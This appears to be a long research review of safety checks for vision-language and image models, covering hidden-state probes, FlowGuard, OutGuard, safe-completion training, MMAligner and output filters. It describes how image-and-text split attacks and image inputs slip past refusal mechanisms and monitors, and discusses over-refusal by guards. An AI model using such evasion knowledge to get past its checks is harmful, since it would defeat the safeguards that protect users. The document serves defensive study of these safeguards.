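If the text-only and image-only predictions had entropies of 4 and 6 bits and the combined prediction had 3, the gain in certainty would be 5 − 3 = 2 bits. Yeon and colleagues expect a positive value for ordinary requests, because a picture usually helps clarify a question. In an attack that splits a harmful request between image and text, the combination can leave the model less certain, making the value negative. The gain in certainty was the most useful of the four numbers for detecting attacks. Leaving it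 out lowered the AUROC by 0.125 on one set of harmful requests and by 0.110 on another.

For training, FlowGuard computes the four numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs. An algorithm called an isolation forest then learns which values are typical, and FlowGuard flags requests whose values are far from typical. About 2,000 questions were enough to reach nearly the same accuracy.

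On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FlowGuard cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 96.0% to 8.7%. The highest success rate with FlowGuard, across all the attacks tested, was 14.2%, for a text-only attack. Yeon and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.4%. FlowGuard also cut the success rate of undisguised harmful requests from 36.8% to 3.1% on a set chosen for harm that depends on image and text together.

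Yeon and colleagues also applied the isolation forest directly to the final hidden states, but this worked much worse. Attacks that combined image and text still succeeded 41.5% to 54.0% of the time. Hidden states vary for many harmless reasons, so an unusual one is a poor sign of harm. A detector needs either labelled examples, like those used to train a linear probe, or a comparison that filters out irrelevant variation.

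### Access, refitting and surface features

A developer who rents a generator through an interface usually can't read its hidden states or router logits, so they can't use a probe. Companies that run their own models don't have this limitation, and Anthropic, for example, uses probes in a cascade. Yeon and colleagues say developers without access to a model's internals can still use FlowGuard, because it needs only next-token probabilities and a partial list is enough. They tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, whose interface returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average. Many interfaces return no probabilities, however, so developers who use them can check only inputs and outputs.

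Probes also have to be refitted for each generator, because the same position in a hidden state means different things in different models. Updating the generator can also change its hidden states, so the developer should at least retest the probe after every update. PGuard's developers say that one training procedure works for models of different depths, because the detector learns which layers to use. Each trained detector still needs its own thresholds, with separate ones for requests and responses and for text with and without images.

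Lee and colleagues call their module a "plug-in" and show that it works with three families of models. But each model needed five or seven passes through the training data on eight GPUs, and training changed the generator as well as the module. Scores on general ability tests changed only slightly, by between −1.2 and +0.3 points. Refitting a linear probe with a few thousand weights takes much less computation, and FlowGuard needs only new measurements on harmless questions. Neither method changes the generator.

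The harder problem is that a probe may learn surface features of its training set, such as a style of photograph or a way of phrasing questions. Zhang and colleagues found that probes often do poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks. Lee and colleagues respond with heat maps in which the Visual Guard Module reacts to the pills, injuries or stolen goods in a picture and not to the background, but a few examples can't rule out that it relies on surface features in other cases. Yang, Ding and colleagues tested their detector on two benchmarks it had not seen in training, and neither generator answered any harmful requests. But both benchmarks contained only harmful requests, so a detector that blocked everything would have done equally well.

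Yeon and colleagues train FlowGuard only on harmless data so that it doesn't learn the features of particular attacks. A classifier they trained on one attack did well on that attack but failed on others, whereas FlowGuard's AUROC stayed at about 0.88 or higher on unfamiliar attacks. FlowGuard can still mistake an unusual harmless request for an attack. Its false alarms and other effects reduced the generator's accuracy from 56.2% to 53.8% on low-quality photographs and from 82.1% to 79.5% on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

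A developer can check a new probe for this problem by leaving a whole kind of harm out of training, as in the router experiment. A random split into training and test data would not have revealed the jump from 14.5% to 83.4%, because every kind of harm would have appeared in both.

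## The case for letting the generating model decide

An input classifier or a probe usually just blocks a request or lets it through, but the generator has more options. If a user asks how to serve the spoiled dish, it can warn that the food looks unsafe to eat. If the photograph is unclear, it can ask how long the dish has been out of the fridge. It can also answer part of a request, for example by explaining what has probably grown on the food but not how to serve it.

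The generator also has the most information. It receives the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any search results along with the image, and it is usually the most capable model in the system. Refusals trained into its weights are also harder to remove than separate checks, although further training can weaken them. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can easily switch separate checks off.

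### From refusing requests to judging answers

Developers traditionally sorted prompts into allowed and disallowed, then trained the model by rewarding it for fully answering the first group and refusing the second. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer unsafe. They gave o3, a reasoning model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with blunter wording.

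A choice between only answering and refusing works especially badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation is harmless but detailed instructions could be dangerous. The developer has to either turn away students and researchers or risk giving too much detail.

Yuan and colleagues' alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. It has two stages.

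In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the generator learns from example answers. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, that has a written policy. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe examples. The developers then train the generator on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. Each example response is a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

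In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6, so training favours the explanation.

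OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The model now judges whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice for wrongdoing. For example, it may now give a broad overview of common car-theft methods, but not a practical guide. It should still decline if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information itself would be acceptable.

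### Results of safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the comparison model only refused. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

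The researchers also asked people to rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The last two columns leave out ties.

| Comparison | Refusal-trained, rated safe | Safe-completion, rated safe | Refusal-trained, more helpful | Safe-completion, more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

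The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A block-or-pass check can't make its failures milder in this way, because a harmful answer that it misses reaches the user in full.

These results cover only text, and they are mixed. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were minor. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast GPT-5 model improved on GPT-4o for illicit content, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures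 to be of low severity.

### Extending the approach to images and speech

For joint harm, the training examples have to keep the model from learning a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a picture contains a knife. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a way to build such examples. A teacher model looks at an image and tries to write a question that seems ordinary by itself but becomes harmful with that image. If it succeeds, the image appears twice in the training data, once with the harmful question and a refusal, and once with a harmless question and a normal answer. The model therefore can't learn to decide whether to refuse from the image alone. The teacher also adds to each refusal one to three sentences offering safe help, much like the third kind of response in safe-completion training.

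Refusals also have to fit the task. In visual grounding, a model locates something in a picture and returns its coordinates, often for other software to use. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains two kinds of refusal, one in plain text and one that keeps the expected format but contains placeholder coordinates. The training mixture combines refusals of harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and ordinary grounding tasks. For example, the model should refuse "Who is the researcher?", which invites a guess based on stereotypes, but answer if the prompt adds that the person on the left has a doctorate. Leaving out either kind of harmless data caused a different failure.

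Other methods focus more on reasoning or on the wording of the response. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to assess the safety of the image, the text and their combination before it answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, but steers the model towards refusals that give reasons and offer alternatives. *ReFrame* (2026) rewrites an unsafe request into a safe related one before the generator answers, and can withhold the original image. The user can still get a helpful reply, but a step before the generator now makes part of the safety decision.

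For speech, OpenAI trained the GPT-Live voice models to respond safely using the same infrastructure as for its flagship models. GPT-Live can pass complex work to those models, and their safety training then applies to the result. On difficult prompts from real conversations, the new models generally did as well as or better than their predecessors. The largest drop OpenAI mentions, from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, was not statistically significant. OpenAI transcribed these recordings before generating the responses, so this test may reveal little about tone of voice. A second test used synthetic speech as input, and the new models matched or beat their predecessors in every category. Red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, also tested the models without the separate safety checks, which can show what the generator's own training contributes.

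Speech does not always make a model less safe than text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi4 gave somewhat more toxic responses to spoken prompts, whereas Qwen2 gave more toxic responses to written ones.

### Why refusals weaken when the request includes an image

Developers build many vision-language models by taking a language model already trained to refuse harmful text, adding an encoder, and training the language model to use the encoder's output. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how well the original refusals survive this process. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, which provides each request both as text and as a combination of image and text. All four open models they tested refused the image versions much less often than the text versions. Refusal rates also fell for two commercial models, from 83.0% to 57.0%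 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.0% to 46.9% for Gemini-3-Flash.

When the open models answered the image version of a request, they had usually recognised the request correctly. The researchers found that between 83% and 98% of these answers, depending on the model, at least partly addressed the original request. A failure to recognise the request in the image therefore does not explain most of these answers.

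The researchers then looked for the cause in the hidden states, using three steps.

1. They ran harmless text requests and harmful text requests that the model refused, and saved the hidden state at the final prompt token. They chose the layer where the two groups differed most, such as layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL.
2. They found the main axis along which the groups differ, which they call the safety subspace. Although "subspace" suggests something larger, it is a single line through a space with thousands of dimensions. A vector d of length 1 points from the average harmless state towards the average refused state.
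3. They took 20 harmless requests and pushed each hidden state along d until the model refused. The median distance needed, τ, is the refusal boundary. They measured it separately for text requests and for requests with images.

A request with hidden state e has position (e − μ)·d along this line, where μ is the average state of harmless requests of the same kind. If τ is 10, the model will probably refuse a harmful request at position 12, which is inside the boundary, and answer one at position 6, which is outside it.

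In a steering experiment, the researchers tested whether this direction still controls refusals when there is an image. For each model, they took 50 harmless requests with images and moved the model's hidden states by the distance τ. The models refused 68% to 92% of the requests when the states were moved along d, 0% to 8% when they were moved in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% when they were moved in a perpendicular direction.

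The high refusal rate along d is partly built in, because the researchers set τ to the distance at which a typical harmless request triggers a refusal. The comparison with the control directions is more informative, since it shows that the direction learned from text can still cause refusals, while an equally large disturbance in a control direction usually does not.

Harmful requests with images don't move far enough in that direction. The table shows how often each model refused and how many harmful requests lay inside the boundary.

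| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Inside boundary, text only | Inside boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism remains intact but that harmful requests with images bypass it. Their evidence supports this conclusion for the direction but is weaker for the boundary, since they had to measure a new τ for requests with images.

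An image does not always make a model less careful. In conversations over several turns, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models showed more awareness of safety when the risk was visible in an image than when only the text conveyed it. MM-SafetyBench used single requests, which may explain part of the difference in results. Whether images weaken a model's caution therefore has to be measured for each model.

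### Moving harmful requests back inside the boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a repair called MMAligner, which trains the model to place harmful requests that include images just inside the existing boundary. One penalty applies when such a request lies outside the boundary, and another grows as the request moves further inside than necessary. Two more penalties keep the hidden states of harmless requests close to their original values, individually and on average.

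The training uses 200 pairs of requests and takes about 0.1 GPU hours. It changes only small add-on weights and adds no delay when the model answers. On 772 other harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, the average refusal rate across the four models rose from 38.1% to 99.8%. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%. Models trained with another method in the comparison also refused nearly all harmful requests, but they refused many harmless ones too.

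The 99.8% figure calls for some caution because the grader counted a response as a refusal even if it declined nothing and only described the image or gave generic information. The test requests also came from the same collection as the training requests. On SaLAD, a separate benchmark of everyday situations, refusals rose from 23.8% to 75.0%, which is a better guide to how the repair would work on new requests.

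The repair also lasted better than standard safety fine-tuning. After further training on 1,000 ordinary prompts, the repaired models still refused 83.0% of harmful requests, while models with standard safety fine-tuning refused 44.3%. This matters for open-weight models, which other developers often adapt to new tasks.

MMAligner can only restore refusals that the language model learned from text. It does not cover harm that exists only in the picture, such as some sexual imagery, because the original model never learned to refuse it. Zhang, Li and colleagues also did not test the method on audio or video. It restores a choice between answering and refusing, which safe-completion training tries to replace, so a developer who wants partial answers to dual-use questions about images would have to train for those separately.

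### How much commercial systems rely on refusals

Users often can't tell whether the generator declined a request or another component blocked it. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, counting a written refusal as model-level and an error or empty response as system-level. Their benchmark has 6,802 scenarios across seven tasks, including editing an image, combining two images and answering questions about an image. Several tasks share the same harmful goal, so the researchers could compare how often each task led to harm.

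The table gives the range of harmful results across the three tasks that produce text and the four that produce images.

| System | Harmful text results | Main source of text refusals | Harmful image results | Source of image refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5–12.7% | Model | 26.4–34.8% | System only |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.5–36.4% | System | 43.5–53.9% | System only |

The lowest rates of harm occurred where the generator made most of the refusals. That fits the case for letting it decide but doesn't prove it, because the two companies' systems differ in many other ways and creating an image is a different task from writing an answer. The researchers may also have seen no model-level refusals for images because of how they accessed the systems. According to OpenAI (2025), the chat model in ChatGPT can refuse before image generation starts.

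Most of the commercial systems' safe results were refusals, not harmless answers or images. Lee, Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that refusals are important to overall safety, but frequent refusals are to be expected because every scenario in the benchmark aims at a harmful result. The benchmark's severity score, where lower is better, gives a refusal 0 and a harmless response 1. A model that gives a safe and useful partial answer therefore scores worse than one that declines, so the benchmark can't show the main advantage of safe-completion training.

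### One model that both helps and judges

The main objection to relying on the generator is that developers train the same model to be helpful and to decide when help would be harmful, and these two jobs can conflict. The safe-completion reward strongly discourages serious violations, but it can favour small ones. Suppose a very helpful answer breaks the policy slightly and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its reward is 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 for a fully safe answer that is less helpful.

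The generator may also be poor at judging its own work. Lee, Cho and colleagues asked models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared the replies with the verdicts of outside judges. Many of the models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from chance. GPT-5 produced the least harmful output overall, yet its agreement was also low, so a generator's safe behaviour is not good evidence that it can check its own answers.

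A developer can instead have a separate reasoning model judge safety, one that isn't rewarded for pleasing the user. This monitor can be about as capable as the generator, and OpenAI uses a safety reasoning model this way for image generation. Capability matters because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the generator can miss harmful prompts that the generator can decode. But a separately trained monitor can still share some of the generator's weaknesses. If it starts from a similar vision-language model, harmful requests with images may fail to trigger a refusal from it too.

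## The case for judging the output

Most of the harm an AI system does to people comes through its output, such as instructions, a picture or a spoken reply. An output filter judges the reply itself, so it can let through a warning about the spoiled dish, whereas an input block would have stopped the system from giving that warning.

Harmless requests can lead to harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. When the generator also reads web pages or documents, text that the user never wrote can steer the answer. An output filter can catch a harmful answer without identifying its cause.

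### Risky requests that get safe answers

Li and Zhan distinguish four cases. Their data are 2,694 requests that pair an image with text. Five language models judged the answers by majority vote. The last two columns show what an error-free check would do.

| Request | Answer | Number | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 500 | Allows | Allows |
| Harmful | Refusal | 578 | Blocks | Allows |
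| Harmful | Warning or general information | 269 | Blocks | Allows |
| Harmful | Harmful content | 1,347 | Blocks | Blocks |

The generator responded safely to 847 of the 2,194 harmful requests (38.6%), and the input check would block all of them needlessly. In 578 of those cases the generator refused anyway, so the block would only replace one refusal with another. In the other 269 it gave a warning, which users would lose. Safe-completion training should make such warnings more common, so users would lose more from an input block if the generator were trained that way.

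*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in a text-only study of seven open models and about 6,000 prompts. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from any model. Only one model failed on 159 of those, and all seven failed on 18. An input classifier that works with any generator has to block every prompt that would draw a harmful answer from even one of them.

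The gap between 53% and 8.5% overstates the problem, because about 84% of the prompts labelled malicious were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. A successful injection doesn't necessarily produce anything harmful.

Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They trained five classifiers to predict whether the answer was harmful, then tested them on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the answer. Four of the five had a precision of 46% to 49% on the prompt alone, so more than half of their blocks would have been wrong. With the answer, their precision rose to between 58% and 64%. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard, was almost useless without the answer but reached 75% with it. However, none of the classifiers had been trained on prompts alone, and one that had been might do better.

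### How OutGuard judges an answer

Li and Zhan's detector, OutGuard, works like a probe because it reads the hidden states that the generator computes as it writes the answer. They train it to recognise harmful answers instead of harmful requests. Their labels apply to whole answers, and most tokens in a harmful answer are innocuous, so the detector has to learn which ones matter.

1. For a given layer, OutGuard collects the hidden states h₁ to h_N of the N tokens in the answer.
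2. A small network gives each token a score s. The token's weight is a_i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)], so the weights add up to 1.
3. The weighted sum z = a₁h₁ + … + a_Nh_N represents the whole answer. A linear classifier uses z to estimate the probability that the answer is harmful.
4. Li and Zhan train one such classifier for each layer and keep those that score above 0.9 on validation data, which left 18 layers in LLaVA 1.6. OutGuard blocks the answer if most of them judge it harmful.

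Suppose an answer has three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 2. Their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so z depends mostly on the third token. A plain average would weight every token equally, so one dangerous phrase in a long, polite answer could have little effect on the result. Training also penalises the classifier for spreading its weight over many tokens. Without that penalty, no layer passed the selection in step 4.

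### OutGuard's misses and over-refusals

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers each detector missed and the percentage of safe answers it blocked. The LoD detector reads hidden states to recognise harmful requests. Li and Zhan also retrained it on their own data, with labels for the answers. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a separate guard model that judges both the request and the answer.

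| Detector | LLaVA 1.6, missed | LLaVA 1.6, wrongly blocked | Qwen 3.5, missed | Qwen 3.5, wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 6.3 | 70.6 | 6.3 | 62.3 |
| QGuard | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LoD | 0.3 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| LoD, retrained | 9.5 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| ProGuard | 18.7 | 64.8 | 19.6 | 68.6 |
| OutGuard | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

The input detectors have high over-refusal rates partly because the measure counts a block as wrong even when the generator also refused the request. In the full data, 847 of the 1,347 safe answers followed harmful requests, so a perfect input check would have an over-refusal rate of 62.9% on a test set with the same mix. LoD's 62.5% is therefore what one would expect from a nearly perfect input check, and it doesn't show that LoD blocks ordinary questions.

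Retraining cut LoD's over-refusal from 62.5% to 11.2% on LLaVA. Most of OutGuard's advantage over the original LoD seems to come from training on this data with labels for the answers, and less from the attention weights and the vote. On two datasets OutGuard hadn't trained on, it missed only 2.1% of harmful answers with LLaVA and 2.6% with Qwen, but it blocked 20.8% and 25.6% of safe ones.

OutGuard did much worse on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to find a murder of crows. Li and Zhan added a generated image to each question. OutGuard blocked 58.4% of the questions with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen. The best of the other detectors did even worse, blocking 70.8% and 77.6%. A check that judged the answers should have let nearly all of these questions through, because a reply about crows contains nothing dangerous.

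### Whether OutGuard decides before the answer is finished

Under Li and Zhan's formulas, OutGuard can reach its decision only after the generator has written the whole answer, although they write that it does so during inference, before the generator has produced the final answer. The sum in step 2 runs over all N tokens of the answer, so OutGuard can't calculate any of the weights until the generator has computed the last token's hidden state. In their inference procedure, OutGuard uses the vote to decide whether to release text that the generator has already written.

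OutGuard's reported average decision time is 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for ProGuard. That is probably the time the classifiers need once the hidden states exist. OutGuard doesn't need a second large model to read the answer, and it can act before the user sees anything. But as described, the model still has to generate the complete answer, and the user has to wait for it.

A developer could instead run the classifiers repeatedly on the partial answer as the model writes it. Mishra and colleagues' text-only results suggest this could work. After 30% of an answer, their classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the researchers did not build a system that stops answers partway, and nobody has shown that OutGuard's weights remain reliable on unfinished answers.

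### The same guards before and after the answer

OutGuard differs from the input detectors in its training as well as in what it judges. To isolate the effect of position, *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same eight guards both before and after one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered, and scored the final response the user received. The table shows five of the guards. The harm score averages five benchmarks of harmful or risky requests, and the help score averages four that also reward useful answers or correct use of context. Higher is better for both.

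| Guard | Harm score, before | Harm score, after | Help score, before | Help score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 92.7 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 85.5 | 82.1 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 85.5 | 80.8 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| JudiAct | 86.2 | 86.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 |

Five of the eight guards preserved more help when they judged the answer, though all eight suppressed more harm when they judged the request. The gain was largest for guards that block a lot. GuardReasoner-Omni, which had the highest image score in its developers' own tests, cut the help score by about 19 points as an input check but by only 6 as an output check. Guards that rarely over-block benefited little from judging the answer instead. Across all nine benchmarks, five guards did better judging the request,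 two did better judging the answer, and one did equally well at both.

JudiAct, the guard built by He and colleagues, chooses whether to allow an answer, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. Suppose a user asks for the elevator and the photograph shows a fire. If the generator gives directions to the elevator, JudiAct can request a revised answer that warns the user and explains how to leave safely. It can also let a refusal through when the generator has already declined a harmful request.

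### OpenAI's checks on generated images

OpenAI measured how well output checks work in a large product, ChatGPT Images 2.0. It tested the output check and the prompt check separately on the same rule-breaking images, which a reasoning model had identified by consensus over ten judgements.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
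| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Without the output check, 156 more rule-breaking images would have got through in standard mode and 242 more in thinking mode, compared with 87 and 107 without the prompt check. This is direct evidence for checking the picture, particularly when the generator reasons about what to draw. The test somewhat favours the output check, because the grader judged the finished images, while the prompt check had to predict what they would show.

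ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, runs safety checks at several points. Language models first refuse requests that violate OpenAI's policy. A safety reasoning model then examines the text and images going into the generator, which includes judging whether an uploaded photo and the requested change together amount to a malicious edit. The same model examines the finished image before the user sees it.

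OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. The table shows the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

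The 1.09% is low for prompts written to cause failures. ChatGPT Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In its own earlier evaluation, the older system let through 27 rule-breaking images in 3,112 attempts (0.9%) in standard mode, so results from different test sets are not comparable.

The "blocked" column doesn't show how much the output check contributed, because it combines blocks at the input with blocks at the output. For sexual content, the system may have refused most of the 89.1% before generating anything, or it may have generated many of the images and then withheld them. The column also doesn't show how many blocked prompts would have produced an acceptable picture. Li and Zhan object to such needless blocks, and finding them would require letting the generator finish and then judging the result.

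According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. If an output check wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, users would lose more than 3 million harmless images a week.

### Answers that look harmless without the request

An output filter that sees only the output can miss harm that depends on context. "Yes, that's the right amount" could be about flour or about a poison. A realistic picture of a person at a political rally may look like an ordinary photograph but be a deepfake of someone who was never there. Many output filters therefore also receive the request, and some developers use exchange classifiers, which judge the request and the answer together.

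A filter that can read the request may judge the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a text-only output filter. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

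The filter never flagged the safe answer without also flagging the harmful one. A filter that used the answers but classified them poorly would sometimes have made that mistake, so Lenin and colleagues conclude that this one was relying on the prompt, which both answers shared. It learned to do this because almost 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could do well without tracking how the answer developed.

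Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the filter on 106,043 new answers. Each safe answer was paired with a harmful answer to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones began safely. They averaged the weights of the original and the retrained copy to get the final model. On six benchmarks, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912 and the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The pairing was important, as an earlier attempt that relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts halved the false positive rate but cut recall by 17 points.

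The final model still missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of safe ones. OutGuard's poor result on XSTest may have a similar cause. The hidden states of answer tokens also contain information about the question, and nearly all the harmless questions in OutGuard's training data were ordinary ones about photographs, so OutGuard may have learned to associate alarming questions with harmful answers.

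### Paying for answers that nobody receives

A filter can judge a finished answer or picture only after the developer has paid to generate it. That money is wasted only on blocked outputs, which should be a small share of ordinary traffic. Checking during generation reduces the waste further. In the text-only tests in *SentGuard*, stopping unsafe answers early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per answer, depending on the benchmark.

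Yang, Fan and colleagues tested their version of FlowGuard on images at step 20 of 50. A simple linear formula turns the unfinished image into a small, rough picture, and a filter removes some of the remaining noise before a classifier judges it. Stopping there avoids the last 30 steps. F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90 on five generators that supplied training data for the classifier, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. Accuracy improves as the picture becomes clearer, so stopping earlier saves more computation but causes more mistakes.

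Stopping a streamed answer early doesn't undo what the user has already seen, so Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text for the most severe categories. Live speech and video leave less time for such a delay.

### When accepting the input is already harmful

For some content, such as child abuse images, a safe answer does not make the exchange acceptable. If a user uploads one and asks for its file size, an output filter would let the harmless answer through even though the service had received, processed and perhaps stored the image. The same applies when a user uploads stolen medical records and asks for a summary without names.

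Someone who keeps asking for help with a biological weapon may be dangerous even if the generator refuses every time, but an output filter that receives only the refusals has nothing to flag. OpenAI separately uses automated systems and people to review conversations for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern.

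## What each check can see

A check can only stop harm that appears in its input. The simplest failure is a text filter that never receives the image. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much protection a guardrail adds to a model, presented the same harmful content to the vision-language model InternVL3-8B in text and in an image. Llama Guard 3, a text-only guard model, blocked 81 of the 100 text versions and none of the image versions. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both text and images, blocked 99 of 100 in each format.

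This difference barely showed in the overall refusal rate. When the harmful content was in the image, the system refused 100 times out of 100 with the multimodal guard and 91 times with a text-only one. InternVL3 itself produced all 91 refusals, so the text-only guard blocked none of the requests.

Giving the check both inputs fixes that problem, but an early check may still lack the information to recognise joint harm, such as a request to serve spoiled food. The study by Zhang and colleagues that introduced this example tests this in the most detail.

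### Where the image and the request first meet

In a step called attention, a language model updates each token's hidden state with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Causal masking sets the weight of every later token to zero. Suppose tokens 1 to 4 represent the photograph and tokens 5 to 8 the question. Token 4 can draw only on the photograph. Token 8, the last token of the prompt, is the first whose state can reflect the whole photograph and question. A probe at the image positions therefore can't take the question into account unless the question comes before the photograph.

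Experiments that alter hidden states also suggest that the final input token matters for the safety verdict. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of safe and unsafe image-text inputs that differ in one detail of the image or prompt. They copied hidden states from the model's run on one input into its run on the other and measured how the verdict changed. Copying changed the verdict at the positions where the inputs differed in earlier layers, and at the final input token in later layers. This pattern held in all three models they tested, though the verdict that copying changed was not always correct.

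### Benchmarks that one input can solve

A high score on a safety benchmark shows that a check combines the image and the request only if the benchmark can't be solved from either one alone. Zhang and colleagues audited five public benchmarks and found a shortcut in the images of each. The middle column shows how well a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe cases using only a coarse grid of each image's colours.

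| Benchmark | AUROC from colours alone | Main shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 0.59 | A probe on the image positions ranks new images well |
| MSSBench | 0.59 | Every image keeps the same label whatever the request |
| MOSSBench (one part) | 0.89 | Colours |
| VLGuard | 0.99 | Colours |
| MMSafeAware | 1.00 | Colours, and images that nearly always keep one label |

Colours were little help on VSCBench and MSSBench, but a probe at the image positions still had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on images it had not seen in training. When new probes were fitted with and without the question, including it never raised the AUROC on new images by more than 0.017. Yet in one test, changing the question flipped between 6% and 32% of an existing probe's verdicts. A probe's verdicts can therefore change with the question even if including the question does little to improve them.

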